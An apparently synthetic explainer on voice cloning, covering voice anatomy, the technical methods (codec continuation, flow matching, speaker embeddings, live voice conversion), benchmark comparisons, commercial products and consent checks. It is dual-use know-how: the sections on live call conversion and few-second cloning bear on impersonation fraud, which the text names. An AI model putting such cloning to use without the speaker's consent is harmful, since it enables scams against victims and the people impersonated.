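# Voice cloning with speech models: how it works, how it is tested and how it is misused

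## What does it mean to copy a voice?

Voice cloning uses software to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person, and the speech can consist of words that person never said. The person is called the target speaker, and the sample of their speech that the software copies is called the reference recording. Ten years ago, making a custom synthetic voice required hours of recordings and a lot of hand labelling. As of late 2026, a few seconds of ordinary audio is enough. People who have lost their speech to illness use voice cloning to speak in their own voices again, and fraudsters use it to pose as a victim's son or employer on the phone.

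Researchers disagree about what counts as voice cloning. In their survey *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) use the term only for systems that turn text into speech, which excludes software that changes one person's speech into another's. They note that other researchers use it for any technique that imitates a speaker. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about harm, because a person who answers the phone hears only the sound, whichever kind of software made it.

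### What makes a voice recognisable

Speech begins at the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx that vibrate as air passes between them. The speed of the vibration sets the pitch. The throat, mouth and nose, together called the vocal tract, then filter the sound, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. This filtering contributes much to a voice's timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness, as a clarinet and a violin do on the same note. *Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on how people recognise speakers, traces the differences between voices to anatomy, such as the thickness of the vocal folds and the shape of the palate, and to the way each person moves the vocal tract.

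Anatomy sets a person's pitch range and much of their timbre. Learning adds the accent and shapes prosody, which is the rhythm, stress, pace and melody of speech. People also have habits, such as taking a breath before a hard sentence or using a favourite filler word. Some habits involve what a person says rather than how they sound. If a man always opens a call with the same joke, a cloned voice will tell it only if whoever writes the script knows about it.

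A person's voice changes with the situation, their health and their age. People raise their pitch when they talk to babies and pets. Over loud background noise they speak louder and higher and stretch their vowels. Whispering reduces or stops the vibration of the vocal folds that gives a voice its pitch. Excitement raises pitch, a cold or a bad night's sleep changes the sound for a day or two, and old age typically lowers women's voices and raises men's. People also read aloud at a different pace and pitch than they use in conversation. Lavan and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this variation, which recorded people over several sessions in neutral, cheerful and unhappy speech and while talking to pets. The variation within one person was large, but it did not exceed the variation between people.

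One person's voice varies enough that strangers can mistake it for several people's. In an experiment that Lavan and colleagues describe, listeners sorted 30 clips of about three seconds each by speaker. The clips came from a television show that the listeners had never seen. There were two speakers, but the listeners thought there were between four and nine. They rarely mistook one speaker for the other and mostly split one person into several.

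Knowing a voice helps, though only partly. *Listeners form average-based representations of individual voice identities* proposes that people learning a new voice extract something like an average from its varied recordings. Recognising a familiar voice may be a separate skill from telling two unfamiliar ones apart. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* cites patients with brain injuries who had lost one of these abilities but not the other.

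A short reference recording captures a person's voice in only one mood and setting. A five-second voicemail greeting, for example, contains no laughing or shouting. To produce an angry sentence in that voice, cloning software must rely on what it has learned from other people's angry speech. The result may be believable even if this person sounds different when angry.

### Three routes to a cloned voice

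Text-to-speech (TTS) generates spoken audio from written text. For voice cloning, the user supplies a script and a reference recording, and the software reads the script in the target speaker's voice. The software has to generate the delivery itself, because a script contains little information about stress or pace.

Voice conversion changes one person's recorded or live speech so that it sounds like another person. The result keeps the original speaker's words, and often much of their timing and melody, but has the target speaker's timbre. This suits an actor who wants control over the performance, or a caller who needs to react to what the other party says.

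Conversational models, which take in speech and answer in speech, are the newest way to copy a voice. In older voice assistants, one program turned the user's speech into text, another wrote a reply, and a TTS system with a fixed voice read it out. A conversational model can do all of this itself, so it generates both the words and the sound. Its provider normally gives it one of a few set voices, but the model also receives the user's voice as input, and these models have sometimes answered in that voice without anyone asking.

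### Codecs, embeddings and speech-language models

Digital sound is a list of air-pressure measurements, commonly 44,100 per second, which is far too many for a model to handle easily one by one. An audio codec is a model that compresses sound into a short sequence of codes and turns the codes back into sound. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec that cuts each second into 15 frames and represents each frame with ten codes, each chosen from 4,096 possibilities. This reduces an eight-second clip from about 350,000 measurements to 1,200 codes, which take up roughly as much storage as a page of typed text. The reconstructed sound differs slightly from the original, but the words and the speaker are still recognizable.

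A speaker embedding discards much more of the recording. It is a list of numbers, computed from the recording, that represents who is speaking, and its length is the same for any recording. In ZONOS3-Mini, a small cloning model from the San Francisco company Zyphra, the list has 192 numbers. A separate network computes them. Developers train such networks to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people.

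ZONOS3-Mini accepts a reference recording as either codes or an embedding. According to Clark and colleagues, the codes carry the speaker's prosody and the recording conditions as well as the speaker's identity, so the copy may reproduce the echo of a kitchen. The embedding is more selective, and it gave closer copies by a software measure of likeness, especially when the reference came from everyday recordings.

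Lavan and colleagues object to any theory of voice recognition that treats a person as a single point in a space of possible sounds, because a point leaves out how widely that person's voice ranges. They were writing about human listeners, but an embedding of one clip is also a single point, so it has the same limitation.

The third component is the speech-language model. It works like a text model, which predicts the next piece of text from the words so far, except that it predicts the next codes from the script and the codes so far. The codec then turns these codes into sound. Azzuni and El Saddik describe VALL-E, a Microsoft model from 2023, this way. It takes a text and a short sample of somebody's speech and generates speech that fits both, keeping the speaker's characteristics and even the emotion in the sample.

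### With or without further training

A developer can use recordings of the target speaker in two ways. One is to fine-tune an existing TTS model, which means training it further on those recordings to adjust its internal numbers until its output matches the speaker. When little audio is available, researchers call this few-shot cloning. Azzuni and El Saddik set the upper limit at five minutes of audio, arguing that more is hard to get in real life.

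Zero-shot cloning copies a voice that was not in the model's training data, without any further training. The model receives a short recording of the voice as an input, much as a chatbot receives a question. The model does not change, so the next user can give it a different voice a moment later. Fine-tuning takes time and some skill and leaves behind a version of the model made for one person, while zero-shot cloning leaves only the audio. A zero-shot model can copy the voice of nearly anyone who has ever been recorded.

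### From twenty minutes to a few seconds

Conventional methods for building a synthetic version of one person's voice used about ten hours of recordings and many hours of human annotation, according to Jin, Mysore and colleagues (2017), in *VoCo*. Their alternative, also called VoCo, was a prototype from Princeton University and the software company Adobe, which demonstrated it publicly in November 2016. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) reported that VoCo needed about 20 minutes of speech and that Adobe called it a research project, not yet a product. fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* gave the same figure, taken from the demonstration, while the published paper gives 20 to 40 minutes. Jin and colleagues set out to insert a word or short phrase into an existing narration and explicitly left full sentences aside, although press reports said VoCo could make a speaker say anything.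 To change "sixteen" to "seventeen", the software generated the new word in a stock synthetic voice, searched the narration for snippets that resembled it (parts of "else", "seventy", "want" and "seen") and stitched them together. Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text* reported that people in a listening test mistook the automatic edits for real recordings more than 60 percent of the time.

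Neural networks then quickly reduced the amount of audio required. In 2017 the Montreal start-up Lyrebird needed one minute, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, and New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018) gave the same figure for the Chinese technology company Baidu. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, released in September 2026, works from 30 seconds, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. The example code on Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* page, from November 2026, calls for a clip of five to ten seconds, and the model runs in real time on a laptop or phone. These figures are not quite comparable. VoCo needed more audio because it had to cut every sound it produced out of the target speaker's own recordings. Lyrebird's co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson told Scientific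 American that voices have a lot in common, so a network that has learned several speakers learns the next one much faster, though more audio would still help. ZONOS3-Mini needs only seconds from the target speaker because Zyphra trained it on 6.1 million hours of other people's speech, or nearly 700 years.

### What people want it for

While VoCo was still in the laboratory, a man with a neurodegenerative disease approached its developers. He could speak only through a machine he controlled with his eyelids, and he wanted his young daughter to hear his real voice. VoCo could not yet do that for him, but later tools have done it for others.

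Sarah Ezekiel, an artist from north London, developed motor neurone disease at 34, while pregnant with her second child, and lost her speech and the use of her hands. Her children grew up hearing her through a robotic synthetic voice, which she operated by looking at letters on a screen. Twenty-five years later, the only usable recording of her own voice was eight seconds on a scratchy VHS tape, according to the BBC's *MND left her without a voice*. The clip was barely audible, according to an Agence France-Presse story in The Standard, *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years* (2025). Simon Poole, who made the copy, used one AI tool to isolate her voice from the recording and another, trained on real voices, to fill in what the clip lacked. The copy kept her London accent and a slight lisp, according to ITC.ua's *Woman speaks in the voice she lost 25 years ago*. Ezekiel told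 the BBC that she felt like crying when she first heard it.

Google intends its two Gemini speech models for games, audiobooks, podcasts, dubbing and voice agents, the automated assistants that talk to customers. Cloning suits dubbing because it lets actors keep their own voices in languages they do not speak. It also lets narrators fix a misread word without returning to the studio, and Jin and colleagues built VoCo for such repairs. Baidu's researchers suggested that a mother might have an audiobook reader tell bedtime stories in her voice.

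### Human, alike, agreed

Arguments about cloned voices often run three questions together. Does the audio sound human? Does it sound like this person? Did this person agree?

A synthetic voice can resemble its target without sounding human. In 2017, Lyrebird demonstrated its system with an invented conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, heard a buzzing noise and a faint robotic sheen in the company's output, and noticed that it lacked the breaths and lip sounds of real talk. By contrast, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS can invent a voice from a written description, such as a high-energy DJ from Melbourne, and the result may sound entirely human even though it is no real person's voice. Jin and colleagues made a similar distinction when they evaluated VoCo. They judged clarity, meaning freedom from popping,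 muffling and other noticeable flaws, separately from individuality, meaning how much the voice sounded like the target.

Likeness also depends on who is listening. A stranger who mistakes real recordings of one person for several speakers is a poor judge of whether a clone matches. Ezekiel was not an ideal judge either, since she said she could no longer really remember her voice. She played the copy to a friend who had known her before the illness, and whose reaction was that her voice had come back. One friend's reaction falls short of a test, but it counts for more than Ezekiel's own impression.

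Cloned audio doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to the copying, so someone has to check consent separately. Constantin reports that Google requires a spoken statement of consent from the owner of the voice, which its system compares with the reference recording before creating the copy. Anyone can download ZONOS3-Mini, however, and clone a voice without a company checking for consent. Ezekiel wanted her voice back, but a stranger who had found the same VHS tape could have used the same tools to produce the same audio. Neither a detector of synthetic speech nor a measure of likeness could have told the two copies apart.

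## How does a model copy a voice from a few seconds of sound?

A cloning model can read a whole page in a person's voice from a three-second clip, which holds about eight words. The model has already learned from other people's speech how the sounds within a voice relate to each other, so the clip only has to indicate which voice to produce.

Some published systems treat the clip as the start of a recording and have the model continue it. Others have the model fill a blank stretch next to the clip, or reduce the clip to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. Most of the systems released in 2026 use more than one of these methods, and a few research teams have switched parts off to see what each contributes.

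### Carrying on from the clip

Microsoft's VALL-E (2023) clones a voice by predicting codec codes, an approach that *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) credits it with introducing. VALL-E's codec cuts each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, so a three-second reference recording becomes 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 codes. The first code describes the frame roughly, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error.

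The model receives the words of the clip, then the new script, then the 1,800 codes. Together they look like a recording that stops after three seconds, with a transcript that continues past that point. The model generates the codes for the rest of the transcript.

Written out, a model of this kind assigns a probability to a whole sequence of codes c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps:

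p(c₁, c₂, c₃, … | text) = p(c₁ | text) × p(c₂ | text, c₁) × p(c₃ | text, c₁, c₂) × …

Training adjusts the model so that it gives real recordings a high probability. In a real recording, the speaker rarely changes halfway through a sentence, so if the first three seconds come from a hoarse old man, by far the likeliest continuation is in the same voice. Developers therefore don't have to program a notion of identity into the system. VALL-E predicts the first code of every frame step by step, then fills in the other seven layer by layer.

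Developers have to make sure that each training clip contains mostly one speaker. Kim and colleagues took more than half of their speech from YouTube recordings that ran from 15 minutes to several hours. They used software to find where the speaker changed, and cut the audio into pieces of 3 to 30 seconds with a single dominant speaker in each.

Newer codecs need far fewer codes. ZONOS3-Mini's codec would use 450 for the same three seconds. *PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amap, Alibaba's mapping division, that uses 75. Shorter sequences are quicker to generate, but codes this sparse lose a lot of acoustic detail that a second model has to restore.

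Continuation also has practical weaknesses. The system needs a transcript of the clip. According to Li, Guo and colleagues, quality also falls when the clip is noisy or very short, and a long clip slows generation.

### Filling a gap

F5-TTS, an openly available model trained on about 100,000 hours of speech, works on a spectrogram instead of codes. A spectrogram is a grid of numbers that records how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment. F5-TTS produces this grid by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they resemble the spectrogram of real speech. A separate program then converts the finished grid into sound.

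Zadorozhnyy, Goksen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models*, set out the mathematics. Let x₁ be the spectrogram of a real recording and x₀ a grid of random noise of the same size. A straight path connects them:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

Here t runs from 0, where the grid is pure noise, to 1, where it is the recording. The velocity, the rate at which x_t changes with t, is constant at x₁ − x₀. If one cell of the grid is −1 in the noise and 3 in the recording, then at t = 0.25 its value is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. Its velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4, so over the remaining 0.75 it rises by 4 × 0.75 = 3 and reaches the recording's value of 3.

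During training the developer knows both ends of the path. The model sees only the half-noisy grid x_t, the time t and some supporting information c, and it has to predict the velocity. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

L = E ‖ m ⊙ ( v(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ) ‖²

In this formula, v is the model's prediction and E is an average over many recordings, noise samples, times and masks. The mask m is a grid of ones and zeros, with ones where part of the recording is missing. Multiplying by m cell by cell (⊙) keeps only the errors inside the gap. The supporting information c is the text and the clean part of the recording.

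The model learns to copy voices by filling in masked parts of recordings. In each training example, a stretch of the recording is blanked out, and the model has to restore it from the words and the remaining sound. A restoration in the wrong voice has a large error, even if every word is right. To clone somebody's voice, the system puts the reference recording first, leaves a blank stretch after it and supplies the words for both. The model then fills in the blank as it did in training, although this time there is no original recording of the missing speech.

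The model starts with noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. A single large step would produce blurred sound, because many different recordings are compatible with the same noise at the start, and the prediction is roughly their average. Each step narrows the possibilities. Zadorozhnyy and colleagues ran F5-TTS with 32 evaluations of the network per utterance, and a faster model, ZipVoice-Distill, with as few as four. Because such a model fills the whole gap at once, the system must fix the length of the new speech in advance, whereas a model that works through the sequence in order can determine the length as it generates.

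Zadorozhnyy and colleagues used an odd feature of this procedure to see how much the model depends on the reference clip. The clean clip stays fixed as supporting information, but a second copy, in the same grid as the new speech, starts as noise, changes at every step and is discarded at the end. The training loss does not include the velocity in this part of the grid, so the copy can drift from its correct path. Since the clip and the noise are both known, the team could calculate the copy's correct value at any time and reset the copy to it before each step.

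These corrections improved the clones without any retraining. On an English test, F5-TTS's speaker similarity (SIM) rose from 0.664 to 0.685. SIM is the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of two recordings, with a maximum of 1. Real recordings of the same people scored 0.734. Similarity rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test. The gains were small, but much of the improvement came from corrections in the later part of the process, so the model evidently uses the reference recording throughout.

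### A separate description of the speaker

A speaker embedding requires no transcript of the reference recording. PilotTTS puts the embedding at the start of the sequence, before the text, so it can influence every later prediction. Other systems use it to adjust the numbers inside the network directly.

Li, Guo and colleagues consider embeddings more robust than continuation, but say that embeddings lose some details of timbre and fail to capture speaking rate and melody. The loss of detail in timbre may not occur in every model, since ZONOS3-Mini's developers got closer copies from an embedding than from codes.

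Developers also have to choose carefully which recording supplies the description. If it comes from the same clip the model has to reproduce, the model can pick up the words or the mood along with the voice. For PilotTTS, Li, Guo and colleagues always took the reference from a different recording of the same person. Because the two recordings contain different words, the model can usefully carry over only the speaker's own characteristics.

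### What each method contributes

*VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (VoxCPM Team, 2026) describes an open model that combines the approaches above. It has two billion parameters, covers 30 languages and was trained on more than two million hours of speech. A language model plans the speech in steps of 160 milliseconds, and a small flow-matching model turns each step of the plan into detailed sound features. These features are ordinary decimal numbers rather than codes from a fixed list, which avoids the loss of detail that codes cause.

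VoxCPM2 accepts a reference recording in two ways. The user can supply the recording and its transcript for the model to continue, as in VALL-E. Alternatively, the recording can go into a separate, marked segment at the front as an example of the voice, with no transcript. The team tested each way alone, then both together with the same clip. Error rates are percentages of words for English and of characters for Chinese, and similarity is SIM times 100.

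| How the model receives the clip | English errors | English similarity | Chinese errors | Chinese similarity | Hard Chinese errors | Hard Chinese similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation only | 1.97 | 72.6 | 1.01 | 77.7 | 8.16 | 72.4 |
| Reference only | 1.81 | 67.0 | 1.10 | 75.3 | 6.85 | 70.0 |
| Both | 1.94 | 75.2 | 0.99 | 79.5 | 7.44 | 74.9 |

(The team's own table appears to have its English and Chinese headings the wrong way round. The arrangement here agrees with its main results.)

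Using both gave the closest copies on all three tests. The separate reference alone gave the least similar copies, but also the fewest mistakes on the hard Chinese sentences. The team thinks it made fewer mistakes because a model with no audio to continue from is freer to choose a rhythm that suits a difficult text.

The team also expected the lower similarity. In training, the separate references came from elsewhere in the same recording session and could differ from the target in fine acoustic detail, whereas a continuation starts exactly where the existing sound ends. Some of the extra similarity from continuation may therefore be to that particular recording, including the microphone and the speaker's mood, rather than to the person.

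PilotTTS conditions its language model on the reference recording in two ways. An existing network produces a speaker embedding, and a second pathway condenses the recording, whatever its length, into 32 vectors that are supposed to capture the manner of speaking. The language model uses both to predict 25 codes per second. A flow-matching decoder then turns the codes into a spectrogram, using the speaker embedding and the recording's own spectrogram as additional inputs.

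When Li, Guo and colleagues removed both pathways into the language model, their system's similarity score fell only from 0.863 to 0.862 on Chinese and from 0.816 to 0.803 on English. This gives little support to their claim that the pathways explain the system's high similarity scores. The voice must have come almost entirely from the decoder, which still had the reference. Pronunciation got worse, with English word errors rising from 1.94 to 2.71 percent and character errors on hard Chinese sentences from 7.8 to 10.6 percent. In this system, then, the pathways mainly help the language model say the right words.

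Qwen3-TTS, from another part of Alibaba, is closer to VALL-E. Kim and colleagues describe it as a large language model that predicts speech codes, trained on about five million hours of data. It also has a network that computes a speaker embedding of 1,024 numbers, which at least one other team has borrowed. The French company Mistral combined the approaches in Voxtral TTS, where a language model determines the content of the speech and flow matching generates the acoustic detail. Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, from October 2026, extended the line to more than 50 languages.

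### Why training on many speakers produces cloning

A model trained on a single narrator could ignore the reference recording because the voice is always the same. With many thousands of speakers in the data, a model that ignored the recording would nearly always get the voice wrong. Using the recording reduces the error on almost every example, so training strongly pushes the model to do so. This also works for speakers who weren't in the training data, because few voices are so unusual that nothing in the data resembles them.

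VoxCPM2's results in Czech and Romanian suggest that a model's ability to copy a voice is fairly independent of language. The model wasn't trained on either language, and it got more than a fifth of the words wrong in both. On speaker similarity, though, it came within 1.5 points of the best system tested.

It is less clear how much data a developer needs. Li, Guo and colleagues trained PilotTTS on 200,000 hours of speech, after cleaning the data and trying to remove synthetic speech from it. The version in their removal experiment was trained on only 60,000 hours but had almost the same similarity scores. The full version made fewer mistakes, getting 1.50 percent of English words wrong instead of 1.94 percent. Figures that Kim and colleagues collected from other systems fit this pattern. IndexTTS2, trained on 55,000 hours, scored 0.709 for similarity on English. Qwen3-TTS, trained on about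 ninety times as much speech, scored 0.715 and made a third fewer errors.

Model size seems to matter more for likeness than the amount of training speech. Kim and colleagues trained two versions of their model on the same 510,000 hours. The version with 0.3 billion parameters scored 0.687 for similarity, and the version with one billion scored 0.749. F5-TTS, which is the same size as the smaller version but had a fifth of the data, scored 0.671. Comparisons between teams' systems are rough because the systems differ in much more than training hours. Still, beyond some tens of thousands of hours, extra speech appears to make a model more reliable without making its copies much closer to the original voice.

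### Cloning as an add-on

A model that can already generate many voices may need few additions to copy a particular one. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) started with a model that makes a video and its soundtrack from a written description. It could produce a woman talking in a kitchen, but the user could not choose whose voice she had.

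The team, from Kandinsky Lab in Moscow, supplied the voice in two ways. They placed a short reference recording before the soundtrack, in the format the model already used for sound, so that its existing layers could relate the new speech to the recording. They also added one layer that uses Qwen3-TTS's speaker embedding to scale and shift the numbers in the audio part of the network. All the weights in this layer started at zero, so it changed nothing at first, and training could increase its influence gradually without damaging what the model could already do.

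That layer was the only new part of the network, but Mikheev and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model, so the ability did not come from that layer alone.

They also gave users a way to trade likeness against accuracy. In a tenth of the training steps they withheld the text, and in another, independently chosen tenth they withheld the reference, so that the model learned to work without them. When generating, the system makes one prediction with no guidance (ε₀), one with the text alone (ε_text) and one with both text and reference (ε_full), and combines them:

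ε = ε₀ + w_t (ε_text − ε₀) + w_r (ε_full − ε_text)

The last bracket is the difference that the reference recording makes. A larger w_r amplifies this difference and moves the output further towards the target speaker's voice. A larger w_t likewise amplifies the effect of the text.

In a test with 674 sentences and 30 speakers, the five-billion-parameter version produced speech closer to the reference recordings than four speech-only systems, including Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS2, as measured by three embedding networks. But it got 5.76 percent of words wrong, against 0.74 to 1.14 percent for those four. Mikheev and colleagues think the speech-only systems make a voice sound as if it was recorded in a studio, whereas theirs reproduces the clip's acoustic quirks and occasionally invents a word. Part of the advantage seems to come from copying the clip. When the team compared the output with an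 average of four recordings of the speaker, the lead over Qwen3-TTS disappeared on one of the three networks and shrank on another.

Voice cloning therefore no longer requires a system built specifically for speech. The developer of a video generator can add it as a feature if an occasional wrong word is acceptable.

### Changing a voice during a call

A TTS model can process the whole script before it makes a sound. Software that converts a voice during a phone call has only what the caller has said so far, and waiting for more adds a delay that the other person may notice. Unlike TTS, it also has to remove the caller's own timbre while keeping the words and, ideally, the intonation.

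One common approach compresses the caller's speech into a representation that holds little more than the words. This removes the timbre but also most of the melody, so the system has to measure pitch separately and feed it back in. It has to wait for a few more frames of sound to measure pitch reliably.

In *Zero-VC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided the wait by changing how they trained their converter. They ran each training recording through anonymisation software, which disguises the speaker but keeps the words and most of the intonation. The converter then learned to rebuild the original from the disguised version, using a two-second sample for the timbre. Anonymisation hid the speaker well: similarity to the original was 0.119, compared with 0.704 for a simpler method based on signal processing. After training, the converter takes the caller's speech directly, without the anonymiser,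 and copies the target speaker's timbre from a short reference recording.

Zero-VC processes sound in 20-millisecond pieces without waiting for later audio. Three earlier live systems needed 40 to 60 milliseconds. Those figures exclude computation time, which for Zero-VC is about 6 percent of the audio's length on a server processor. They also exclude the phone network's delay, which may well be longer than either.

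Li, Fang and colleagues trained the converter on about 460 hours of speech, far less than TTS models use. That figure somewhat understates the data behind it, because the converter relies on other networks already trained on much larger collections. Its task is also easier in one respect, since the caller supplies the pronunciation and timing. The copies are less like the target speaker, with a similarity score of 0.521 on English test clips, where recent TTS models score around 0.7. The intonation also follows the caller's fairly closely, so someone who wants to pass for a particular person on a live call still has to imitate how that person speaks.

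### How much audio products ask for

Commercial services use longer voice samples than research models need. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, for example, uses a 30-second sample. Google released it to developers and in its apps Gemini Notebook and Google Vids in September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*).

The voice company ElevenLabs released its Eleven v4 model the same month. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) say it captures speakers' identities with a new method and can carry a voice into more than 90 languages. In its general instructions for customers, which may be older than v4, ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of audio for an instant clone but accepts as little as ten seconds. For a professional clone, it recommends 30 minutes to three hours.

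These amounts of audio probably reflect a need for consistent quality more than a technical limit, since VALL-E and ZONOS3-Mini can copy a voice from a few seconds. A longer sample is more likely to include a clean stretch and covers more of the sounds and moods that paying customers will want.

The two ElevenLabs services also work differently. Instant cloning leaves the model unchanged, like the zero-shot systems above. Professional cloning fine-tunes the model, which ElevenLabs says normally takes three to six hours. The company promises a "convincing likeness" from the first and the finer details of the voice from the second. These are a seller's claims, but the reasoning behind them is sound. An hour of recordings contains real examples of many things that a short clip lacks, such as how the person asks a question or sounds when tired, and fine-tuning can build them into the model. It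 can't do much about what the recordings leave out. If the customer read a script in a calm voice the whole time, the model will still base any shouting on other people's voices.

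## Can models copy accent and speaking style, and whose voices do they get wrong?

A few seconds of speech reveal most of a person's timbre, because the same throat and mouth filter every word. Speaking style takes longer to show. A three-second clip may contain one pause and no questions, which is too little to show whether the speaker usually hurries or trails off at the ends of sentences. Accent is in between. Even a short clip contains some of the sounds that mark an accent, but if it lacks a word like "bath", the model has to generate that vowel without an example from this speaker.

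### How much audio a speaking style takes

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open cloning models with reference recordings of different lengths. Speaker similarity rose quickly as the recordings lengthened to about 8 to 12 seconds, and much more slowly after that.

Prosody keeps improving with much longer reference recordings. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended Qwen3-TTS to accept up to half an hour of reference speech. They tested it on 37 Chinese and English speakers, using real recordings of the same person saying each sentence for comparison. As the reference grew from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, the copies moved closer to the speaker's own pace, emphasis and intonation, with the best results at around ten minutes. Speaker similarity hardly changed.

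A longer recording alone did little to improve pace and intonation. Before its last stage of training, the extended model did about as well with ten minutes of speech as the original Qwen3-TTS did with ten seconds. The last stage taught it to get more from the long recording. Listeners then rated its prosody 3.53 out of 5 for closeness to the real recordings in both Chinese and English, compared with 2.94 in Chinese and 3.13 in English for the original model.

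Delivery also depends on the words being spoken. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of sentences by the same speaker. Pairs with similar wording were closer in prosody than randomly chosen pairs about 63 percent of the time. A clip of someone telling a joke is therefore a poor guide to how they would sound offering condolences.

*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes the same problem from the developer's side. A flat reference recording can produce flat speech even when the text calls for feeling. The paper's method keeps the speaker's timbre but chooses a delivery that suits the text. This may make a better audiobook, but the delivery may not match how the speaker talks.

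Speaker embeddings don't help much with style either. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and represent rhythm poorly.

### MimicLM: learning to imitate from swapped recordings

Researchers call voice conversion "voice imitation" when it copies the target speaker's accent and style as well as their timbre. *MimicLM* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes one such system.

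The ideal training example for voice imitation has three recordings: someone saying a sentence, the target speaker saying something else, and the target speaker saying the original sentence in their own way. Few such sets exist. A developer can generate the third recording with a TTS model, but then the imitation model learns to reproduce synthetic speech, including whatever the TTS model gets wrong about the speaker.

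Feng and colleagues made the first recording synthetic instead. Suppose they have one real recording of Ben and two of Anna, who says "I am so happy" in one of hers. A TTS model called CosyVoice 2 reads "I am so happy" in Ben's voice. MimicLM receives this synthetic speech and Anna's other recording, and has to produce her real recording of "I am so happy". Anna's two recordings are next to each other in the dataset, so they usually have the same accent and mood. The team built such examples from recordings of 620,000 English speakers and checked the wording with a speech recogniser. This check removed a third of the examples and left 8.5 million, or about 18,000 hours.

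A model that changes the timing of speech is more likely to drop words. To prevent this, MimicLM generates a transcript along with the sound, alternating five pieces of text with one second of audio (25 codes). A second of speech normally contains about three pieces of text, so the transcript runs ahead of the sound and guides it.

The synthetic inputs caused a problem of their own. On a test with synthetic source recordings, the model got 4.3 percent of words wrong, but with real ones, which are what users would supply, it got 15.8 percent wrong. The team tried to correct this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. MimicLM generated eight versions for each of 150,000 inputs, and software scored them for word errors and likeness. One version counted as better than another only if it was no worse on any score. The training loss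 is:

L = −E log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the input, y_w the better version and y_l the worse one. π is the probability of an output under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the model before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better version and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. The team trained the model this way twice, first emphasizing accuracy and then likeness.

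Errors on real recordings fell to 13.8 percent, still far above the 3.6 percent on synthetic ones. Part of the remaining gap may reflect how messy real recordings are, since Vevo, a competing system trained on real speech, also did worse on them.

MimicLM, Vevo and another voice imitation system, SeedVC v2, scored as follows on a standard English test. The software scores are cosine similarities, and listeners rated clips from 1 to 5.

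| | SeedVC v2 | Vevo | MimicLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words wrong (%) | 6.32 | 9.10 | 8.25 |
| Speaker similarity, software | 0.553 | 0.652 | 0.601 |
| Accent similarity, software | 0.653 | 0.727 | 0.699 |
| Speaker similarity, listeners | 3.03 | 4.32 | 4.62 |
| Accent similarity, listeners | 3.82 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Naturalness, listeners | 3.14 | 3.85 | 4.71 |

Preference training made MimicLM much better here. Without it, the system got 12.8 percent of words wrong and scored 0.571 for speaker similarity. Even with it, SeedVC v2 made fewer errors than MimicLM, and Vevo scored higher on both software measures of likeness. Listeners ranked MimicLM first for speaker similarity and clearly first for naturalness, but only ten people took part, and they judged 20 pairs of clips. Vevo led on accent in that test, but within the margin of error.

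The software's accent score may also be unreliable. The original SeedVC, which changes only timbre, scored 0.684 for accent and got only 3.25 percent of words wrong. Its accent score was higher than that of its successor, which is supposed to copy style, and almost as high as MimicLM's. Unless the speakers in the test happened to have similar accents, the score probably reflects timbre as well as accent.

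In a smaller experiment with 840,000 examples and no transcript, the swap itself raised speaker similarity only modestly, from 0.547 to 0.555, while word errors rose from 18.3 to 20.7 percent.

### Marking accent errors piece by piece

People find it hard to separate accent from voice too. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) asked 25 listeners, 19 of them American, to rate speech in ten English accents, including clones from 15 systems. Clips rated higher for speaker similarity also tended to be rated higher for accent similarity, with a correlation of 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match). Listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave higher ratings than those who didn't.

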